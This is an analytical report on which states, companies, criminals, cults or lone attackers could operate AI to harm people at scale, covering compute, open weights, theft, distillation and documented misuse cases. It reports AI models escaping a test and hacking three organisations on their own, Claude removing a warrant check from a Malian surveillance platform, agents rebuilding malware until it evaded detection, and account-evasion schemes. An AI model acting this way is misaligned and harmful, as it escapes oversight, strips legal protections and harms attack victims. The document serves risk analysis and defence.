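# Who would operate AI systems meant to harm humanity: states, companies, terrorists or criminals

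## What does it mean to operate a malicious AI system aimed at humanity?

A malicious artificial intelligence (AI) system aimed at humanity is one that a person or organisation uses to kill, injure or subjugate people on a very large scale. The malicious intent is the operator's, and the system itself may be an ordinary commercial product. Possible operators include governments, armies, companies, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and individuals, and they differ greatly in their aims and abilities.

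The *developer* of such a system is the organisation that trained the model, the program at its core. The *operator* is the person or organisation that decides what the system does, whoever built it. A military laboratory that trains a model and then uses it against an enemy is both. A fraudster who pays a monthly fee for a company's chatbot is only an operator. Operators are most independent of developers when they use *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. The country where a model was developed is therefore weak evidence of who operates it.

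A *state actor* is a government body, or a group that acts on a government's instructions. Everyone else is a *private actor*, from large technology companies to individuals. Some private groups are *proxies*, which a state funds, directs or tolerates because they act in its interest. An *insider* is someone with authorised access to a system who uses it against the organisation's wishes or against the public. Both ministries and companies can have insiders.

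### Malicious use, accident and loss of control

Harm from AI counts as *malicious use* only if a human operator intends it. A well-documented example is scammers cloning the voice of an executive or a relative to trick a victim into transferring money. In an *accident*, nobody intends the harm, as when a company unknowingly installs faulty code written by an AI system and a service fails. In a *loss of control*, an AI system acts without any human's direction and people cannot readily stop it. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations on their own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. These are only partial examples of loss of control, because the models acted without a human's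 direction but were not necessarily hard to stop.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by whether the harm is intentional and whether a human or an AI acts. It classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional acts by humans.

Real cases may be harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that someone instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. It is very uncertain how many people hold such motives. Whoever gave the instruction would be the operator at first, even if nobody was directing the system a week later. A malicious operator can also cause more harm than it intended. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a state that wants to force other governments to submit by using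 nuclear missiles, and has to guess how many it can fire before the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone, including its own people. If it guessed too high, its deliberate attack would cause an extinction it did not intend.

*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. Even in the article's bioweapon scenario, which comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, humans oversee and carry out the attack. Some experts reject doomsday scenarios altogether. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the reporters that the doomsday arguments are unsound and help AI companies recruit.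 His objection is much stronger against extinction scenarios than against attacks that kill hundreds or thousands, which people have carried out without AI.

### Why the operator matters as much as the machine

Torres complained in 2016 that scholars of existential risk (threats of extinction or of permanent and severe decline) had catalogued dangerous technologies in detail but lumped their possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, and a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. A dangerous tool does nothing until an agent uses it, as when someone engineers a pandemic or launches a missile. Torres calls this pairing the agent-tool coupling.

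*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) presents a thought experiment about two worlds. World A is full of weapons capable of destroying it, and nearly all of its citizens can reach them, but they are pacifists. World B is inhabited by psychopaths and has a single such weapon, which a quarter of the population can reach. World A is preferable once we know who lives in each, although anyone who counted only weapons would prefer B.

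A calculation in the same article shows that a world of peaceful people would still not be fully safe. Suppose 500 people out of ten billion have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody presses is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so disaster within the decade is more than 99 per cent likely. Torres is writing about accidents, but the arithmetic is the same for deliberate presses, so even a very rare motive becomes dangerous when very many people have access.

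AI fits the scheme imperfectly. Torres counts a narrow AI system as a tool, and a machine with human-level intelligence or above as an agent. Today's *AI agents*, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, fall between the two. As long as a human has set the goal, that human is the operator. Such an operator may need fewer accomplices than earlier attackers did.

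### Extinction, domination and mass harm

An operator hostile to humanity could want to kill everyone (*extinction*), rule everyone (*domination*), or kill or injure very many people (*mass harm*). Whether the operator is more likely to be a government or a private actor depends on the aim.

According to Torres, an agent who deliberately seeks human extinction must be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that it places no value on its own survival and wants every other human dead. Few agents meet both conditions. States generally want to defend or enlarge their territory, which they cannot do if everyone is dead. Political terrorists want to change the world, and even suicide bombers die for a group they want to survive. The remaining candidates are almost all private actors: some apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, and individuals with a grudge against everyone. Torres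 found no notable group that had combined suicide with omnicide.

The suicidal condition is looser than it looks, though, because it depends on what the agent expects. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, looked forward to a Third World War that it believed its members would survive. A group with that belief can work towards a catastrophe that would in fact kill everyone, without wishing to die.

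An operator that seeks domination needs living subjects, so its aim involves neither suicide nor omnicide. It has to hold territory and supervise people for years, which favours organisations with staff, money and force, chiefly states and perhaps a very powerful company. Torres describes two routes to a world dictatorship. A hostile state could expand until it governed everyone, or a demagogue could capture a world government that had started out benevolent. In the second case, the operator comes from inside a legitimate institution.

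The threshold for mass harm is far lower, and both kinds of actor can reach it. Two American state laws give a rough idea of where it begins. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a risk as catastrophic if it contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The dollar figure is a poor guide here, since a large theft could reach it without hurting anyone. Many wars and terrorist attacks have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

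AI might further widen the range of possible operators. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI lowers the barriers to large attacks that only nation-states could previously carry out. It again uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin killed 12 people, and argues that the group could have done far worse with AI assistance. Private groups may also be more willing to attack than states because they fear retaliation less, a point *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes about attacks on critical infrastructure. It also notes that state-level attackers have already cut off power in Ukrainian cities without AI. There are therefore many candidates for causing mass harm among both states and private groups, and comparing them depends on who is capable and who would be deterred.

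### Eleven possible creators

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) contains an early list, with eleven entries, of those who might deliberately create a malevolent AI. The table gives the purpose the paper attached to each entry, then the class of operator and the aim that the entry most closely matches.

| Entry in the 2016 list | Purpose | Class of operator | Nearest aim |
|---|---|---|---|
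| Military | Cyber-weapons and robot soldiers, for dominance | State actor | Domination |
| Governments | Hegemony, control of people, the fall of other governments | State actor | Domination |
| Corporations | Monopoly by illegal means | Company | Domination, of markets at least |
| AI safety researchers, if unethical | Problematic AI that justifies their funding and jobs | Insider | None |
| AI risk deniers | Proof that AI is safe, with caution ignored | None: a source of accidents | None |
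| Criminals | Systems that take on the risk and responsibility for them | Criminal | None; mass harm as a by-product |
| Black hats (malicious hackers) | Theft, or destruction of computer infrastructure | Criminal, or state actor if a government employs them | Mass harm, in the destructive cases |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world | Terrorist group or cult | Extinction |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books | Lone attacker | Mass harm |
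| Depressed people | Suicide by means of AI | Lone attacker | None |
| Villains | Taking over the world | Any class | Domination |

Pistono and Yampolskiy call the list very far from comprehensive. They stress how numerous such agents could be but assign no probabilities or ranking, so an army with a national budget gets one line, the same as a despairing individual. The list has more private entries than state ones, but that is not evidence that private actors are the greater danger.

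The entries are also of different kinds. "Military" and "corporations" name organisations, "black hats" a skill, "villains" an ambition, and "psychopaths" and "depressed" a state of mind. One attacker could therefore fit several entries, because armies belong to governments, hackers work for armies and gangs, and a psychopath might lead a cult. Some entries hardly belong. The risk deniers are careless, not malicious. The depressed may want only to end their own lives, whereas extinction, by Torres's reasoning, would also require a wish to kill other people. The list omits proxies and terrorists with political aims.

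Security specialists more often sort attackers by type of organisation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adopts a scheme that the Canadian government and IBM both use: nation-states, cybercriminals, hacktivists (who hack for a cause), terrorist groups, thrill seekers and insiders. These categories can overlap. Criminal gangs often live in countries that shield them from their foreign victims, the governments of those countries may direct or influence them, and some gangs include government hackers working on the side. For AI, the useful categories are much the same, with AI companies added: states, companies and their insiders, criminals, terrorist groups and cults, and lone attackers.

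### How to compare the candidates

A detective's questions about motive, means and opportunity apply to all of these classes. *Motive* is wanting one of the three aims badly enough to accept possible retaliation, prison or death. *Means* covers skill, money, computing power and access to a good enough model. The most demanding cases require a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in existence at the time. *Opportunity* is the chance to act before someone notices and intervenes. It is greater where *attribution*, establishing who was behind an attack, is difficult. A candidate who lacks any one of the three is not a realistic operator.

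These questions rule candidates in or out. To compare those who remain, risk analysts use a formula:

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

Anterola and colleagues apply it to misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. The attempt rate is the number of attacks people try in a year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the attempt rate further, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI could both lead new people to try attacks and let existing attackers work faster.

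The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds. An attack usually needs several steps, and if all of them must work, their probabilities multiply. Five steps that each have an 80% chance of working give an overall chance of about 33%. Help with a single hard step can therefore greatly increase the success rate. Severity is the harm a successful attack does, in deaths, injuries or money.

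A gang that attacks every day for small sums and a state that might attack once in a generation could cause the same expected harm. Motive and opportunity mostly affect how often an actor attempts an attack, while means mostly affect how often attempts succeed and how severe the harm is. States tend to have the means, so the debate about them is largely about whether they would ever try. Cults and lone attackers tend to have the motive but lack the means, so the debate about them is largely about whether they could succeed and how much harm they could do.

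The effect of AI is the difference between two such products, one with AI and one without. *Uplift*, how much better someone performs a dangerous task with AI than without it, can affect any of the factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, presents nine models of cyberattacks and reports uplift in seven. The number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, which counts against any simple claim that AI favours lone amateurs over states. These results are tentative and predate the most capable current models.

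How a developer releases a model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can reach through the developer's own servers. The factor is below 1 if access is restricted and can be above 1 if the weights are open.

The formula works best for harms that recur, such as fraud or ransomware, where past cases give some idea of each factor. Extinction has no past cases, and the harm of domination can't be measured in deaths or dollars, since its victims may all be alive. Even for mass harm, the numbers in the formula are mostly judgement. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber values as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a threshold.

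## Who has the models, computing power and money to run one?

An operator can obtain a capable AI system by training one, renting one through a company's service, downloading an open-weight model, or stealing or copying someone else's. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but renting one can cost as little as a monthly subscription. A developer can cut off a customer who rents its model, but it cannot stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using them.

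### Training a frontier model

The narrowest measure of a frontier model's cost is the price of the final training run, which produces the model the developer releases. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts this cost with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By July 2026, the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

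Developers spend much more on research than on the final training run that follows it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A newcomer starting from nothing would therefore need billions, but a rival that learned from the leaders what works could match them for a fraction of the price.

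The leading developers' total bills are larger still, because they also serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Gangs, cults and almost all individuals cannot afford training at this scale. A large state could, but it would also need the chips.

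### Who owns the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI found, so ownership is becoming more concentrated. Google alone had about a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

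In the same ownership data, Chinese customers have just over 5%, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that such renting is generally legal under American export controls. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%. Even with the top of the range added, the whole country would have roughly half as much computing power as Google owns. China may also have computing power that nobody outside the country has counted. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

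China will find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But a small share of a huge total is enough to train a strong model, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model China can run more than its ability to build one.

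Russia is in a much weaker position than the United States and China, which together hold about 82% of the world's AI computing power. Russia shares the rest with every other country. It has also long relied on foreign technology. In 2014, when the first Western sanctions arrived, foreign products made up 64% of Russian spending on software, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives two recent examples of Russians using other countries' models. A hacking group linked to the Russian state used Claude, and someone handling data from an agency associated with the Defence Ministry sent requests to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Two cases prove little about a whole government, but they are consistent with Russia using frontier models that it cannot train itself.

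How much computing power governments own is much less clear. Epoch's ownership data have categories for the big American companies, xAI and Chinese customers, but none for governments. The five American companies and the Chinese customers account for about three-quarters of the total, so governments outside China can own only part of the remaining quarter, shared with smaller cloud companies and other private buyers. A government that wants to train a frontier model will almost certainly need a company's chips and staff. It can pay for them or, in an emergency, try to seize them, and companies have no comparable power over governments. Ownership figures therefore understate what the American and Chinese states could use if they were determined.

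Chips also determine how many AI agents an operator can run at once. Epoch estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open-weight ones. Someone who wants to cause mass harm might need only a few agents. An operator seeking domination would have to watch and manage whole populations for years, which could take millions of agents. Only the owners of large data centres, or governments able to command them, could run that many.

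### Renting a model through a company's service

A customer who rents a model can use the product of billions of dollars' worth of research without owning any chips, but the developer keeps control of the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that while a model stays on servers the developer controls, the developer can update the safety filters, monitor how people use it, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down. A developer can also keep its strongest models from the general public, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.

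Some users evade these controls. Anthropic bars users in China, Russia and Iran, and its systems can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Resellers get around the ban by opening thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys, and one reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals also steal keys directly, and in one case attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks.

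Still, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt at copying, in the cases it described from December 2025 to August 2026. It could report only the misuse it noticed, so the true record may be worse. The pattern suggests that determined customers can reach good models but have more trouble reaching the most closely guarded ones. Renting therefore suits an operator whose task is short or looks innocent. It is a poor choice for a campaign lasting years, because the developer might cut off access at any time.

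### Downloading an open-weight model

An operator who downloads a model gives up some capability compared with using the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

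Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the companies that develop them, and any government they work with, may be further ahead of people who download models than the figures show.

General ability can also be a poor guide to dangerous ability. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind in Raschka's comparison when its weights came out. British and American government testers assessed its hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, seemingly a comfortable distance behind the top American models' average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,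 study shows*).

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that K3.1 Pro was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, on three simulated corporate networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Still, about five months after Anthropic introduced this level of hacking ability and kept it from the general public, anyone could download it. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

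#### Why a release cannot be undone

A model's weights are a file, and once people have copied it, the developer cannot delete their copies. The download leaves out any filters that run on the developer's servers. Any tendency to refuse dangerous requests is trained into the weights, so it is included, but further training can remove it. Zhang adds that users can secretly train new harmful abilities into the model. Such tampering is not always necessary, since K3.1 Pro, as released, refused none of the hacking tasks that the AI Security Institute gave it.

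Before releasing a model, a developer can also try to limit misuse by leaving dangerous material, such as examples of cyberattacks, out of the training data. This is unlikely to remove the danger, because much of what it takes to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. A user could also train the model on the missing material.

#### Having the file and being able to run it

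Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can halve that, but the model is still far too large for a home computer. Moonshot, its developer, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run short of computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

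A small group could rent the hardware instead. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and cloud companies rent out much of the rest. Small-scale use is cheap. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42 to run in the British tests of K3.1 Pro. But a cloud company keeps customer records and can close an account, so a group that rents still depends on the company. A group that wants total privacy has to own the machine and accept a weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025.

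### What a $1 million capability costs two years later

A capability that only a rich operator can afford today may soon be cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

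Suppose that some task costs $1 million in AI use today. If its price falls 13-fold a year, the cost after *t* years is:

**$1,000,000 ÷ 13ᵗ**

The cost would be about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. It would fall from a sum that only a company, a state or a well-funded gang could easily spend to one that many individuals could raise.

The average hides a good deal. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method, adjusting the posted prices of thousands of models for their quality, and found that prices only about halved each year. Counted per completed task, the buyer's price stopped falling altogether, because newer models generate so much more text while they reason. The same $1 million gives very different results under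 these assumptions:

| Assumed fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye's average) | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 4.7-fold a year (their rate for older capabilities) | $213,000 | $45,000 |
| Roughly half each year (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $480,000 | $230,000 |
| No fall (Zhu, per completed task) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The first two rows are probably the better guide for a malicious operator who can choose the cheapest model that does the job. The last row may be closer for long, open-ended work in which the AI system has to try many times.

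The 13-fold estimate is also narrow. According to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the underlying study used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures the ability to attack anyone. The estimate covers only the price of using a model. An attack also requires such things as materials, accomplices and staying hidden, and nothing suggests that these are getting 13 times cheaper a year. Defenders benefit from the same fall in prices. Cheaper AI therefore shortens the time during which only the rich can afford a particular capability, but it does not make a cult as capable as a state.

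### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals a closed model's weights gets everything that downloading an open model would provide, and a more capable model, but still needs the chips to run it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard such a theft is and divides attackers into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation. The last column of the table matches each tier to the operators this report covers.

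| RAND's tier | Approximate resources | Nearest class of operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Lone attacker |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual criminal |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee | Criminal gang; insider |
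| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Capable state |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The few strongest states |

RAND pairs each tier with a level of security that would probably stop it. A developer that can withstand the third tier but not the fourth is therefore secure against theft by most private actors but not by states. Russia's shortage of chips initially matters less for theft than for the other routes, because its intelligence services have many experienced hackers.

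The staffing figures may already be out of date. Anthropic describes individuals who used AI to sustain campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. If AI agents can replace most of a ten-person team, attackers with a second-tier budget may be able to do third-tier work. It is harder to know whether the same is true of the upper tiers, because those operations also rely on years of preparation and on powers that only states have, such as intercepting communications.

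### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

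In the largest case Anthropic has measured, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, an average of more than 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The operators wanted Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic says they used to help train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot, and smaller campaigns to DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

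Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in stopping them, and outsiders cannot easily check its attributions. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copies gained. Distillation does not turn a model into Claude, and the copier still needs its own model and the chips to train it. Distillation is therefore best understood as a way to make training cheaper, mostly for companies and states that could already train models.

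Other operators might later benefit from distilled copies of Claude. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to such copies. It also reports that in its own research, copying general reasoning improved dangerous biological and hacking skills, even when the exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. If the company that made a copy publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Moonshot publishes its weights, but it is unknown how much of K3.1 Pro's ability came from Claude.

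### The four routes compared

The entries below are judgements only about the means each class has at the end of 2026, not about whether anyone in it would want to use them against humanity.

| Operator | Training a frontier model | Renting | Downloading | Stealing or copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States government | Yes, through American companies | Yes | Yes | Able to, with little need |
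| Chinese government | Yes, through Chinese companies, with far fewer chips | Chinese services freely; American ones by evasion | Yes | Yes |
| Russian government | Unlikely | Foreign services, in some cases by evasion | Yes | Theft plausible; copying limited by lack of chips |
| Leading AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copying on a large scale, by Anthropic's account |
| Insiders at those companies | Only with the employer's resources | Already have access | Yes | Yes, if internal security is weak |
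| Criminal gangs | No | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes, on rented or stolen computing power | Theft only where security is weak |
| Terrorist groups and cults | No | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes, on rented servers or with smaller models | Unlikely |
| Lone attackers | No | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes, mostly smaller models | Very unlikely |

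## Who has been caught misusing AI so far?

Most public evidence about who misuses AI comes from the companies whose models the culprits used. Anthropic and OpenAI employ investigators who look for malicious users, ban their accounts and publish some of the cases. Because these reports describe actual attempts, they are better evidence of motive than any estimate of who could afford a data centre. But they have large gaps, since each company sees only its own customers and decides what to disclose.

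### Anthropic's 37 cases

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is the most detailed account of AI misuse. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation by seven Chinese AI companies. It describes 37 cases, not counting distillation. Anthropic does not total them by type of operator, but its descriptions are specific enough for a rough count. In the table, "state-linked" covers government bodies, their contractors, and research or weapons work that a state funds or would probably buy. "Commercial" means firms that sell influence or surveillance services.

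| Area | State-linked | Criminal | Commercial | Political groups and individuals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Influence operations | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Surveillance | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Conventional weapons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Biological misuse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **37** |

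State-linked operators make up 57% of the cases and criminals 11%. These shares don't represent all misuse, because Anthropic picked notable or new cases, which favours spies over ordinary fraudsters. It also counts a group of extortionists with thousands of victims as one case, the same as a single Kenyan operator who produced political tweets in batches of 50. Criminals could easily outnumber states among everyone the company bans.

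Some of the classifications are also debatable. In one case, Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. At least two of the hackers were undergraduates. The documents they collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic does not say that anyone in government gave them orders.

### Spying and surveillance by states

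Surveillance cases are the largest group of state-linked cases. In China, a local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual. Another Chinese unit, which gathers intelligence on religious groups, used to consist of many teams of analysts. A single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, an organisation with offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year.

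The system with the widest reach is in Mali, where a single consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks for the state intelligence service. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that compiles files on individuals. One person with an AI system did the work of an engineering department, but the platform could not have monitored anyone without access to the phone networks, which presumably came from the state.

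The clearest case of state hacking is a Russian group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Detection used to slow attackers down, because they had to write new tools whenever defenders recognised the old ones.

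### Criminals and lone operators

The criminals in the report wanted money, and several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software company and stole the data of about 200 of its client organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

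A Russian-speaking extortionist tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. Later, the same person attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The extortionist tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

Fraud that takes little skill can reach many people. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas posing as people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversations going. Some criminals use AI for more ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing routines more efficient and free of errors.

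The lone operators mostly had political motives. A French-speaking hacker targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and breached at least 14 of them. The hacker then used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine where anyone could look up people affiliated with a particular political movement by name. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to invent news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

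### Has AI closed the gap between states and lone operators?

Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field" between small criminal groups and state-sponsored ones. It now tells the two apart more by their intent than by their sophistication. The hacking cases support this claim. The French-speaking hacker, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian spies all built their own tools, had AI agents do much of the work and handled many victims at once, which until recently took a whole team.

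The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and similarly found that attackers use AI to work faster but rarely to attack in new ways. Anthropic cautions that how autonomously an AI acts and how much harm it does are separate matters. Humans still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, and they directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

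States also have advantages that AI does not supply. One Chinese operator, probably a contractor for state security, used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. A private individual could now use AI the same way, but the operator singled out people whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, and only someone working with the Chinese police could use those relatives as leverage.

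The comparison also covers only people who used Claude. If a state's best hackers use their own models, Anthropic has compared lone operators only with state teams willing to use an American company's product. The attack models discussed earlier did not consistently favour weak attackers either. AI has probably closed much of the gap in hacking labour between individuals and states, but the claim that it has made individuals as dangerous as states goes well beyond the evidence.

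### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a state using AI to attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, that targeted about 30 financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and large technology companies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims.

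The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a framework that divided each attack into small tasks. Human operators chose a target. Copies of Claude then surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what they found. An operator read the report and decided whether to break in. After a break-in, Claude searched the victim's data for anything valuable, and an operator approved what to take. In one such sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

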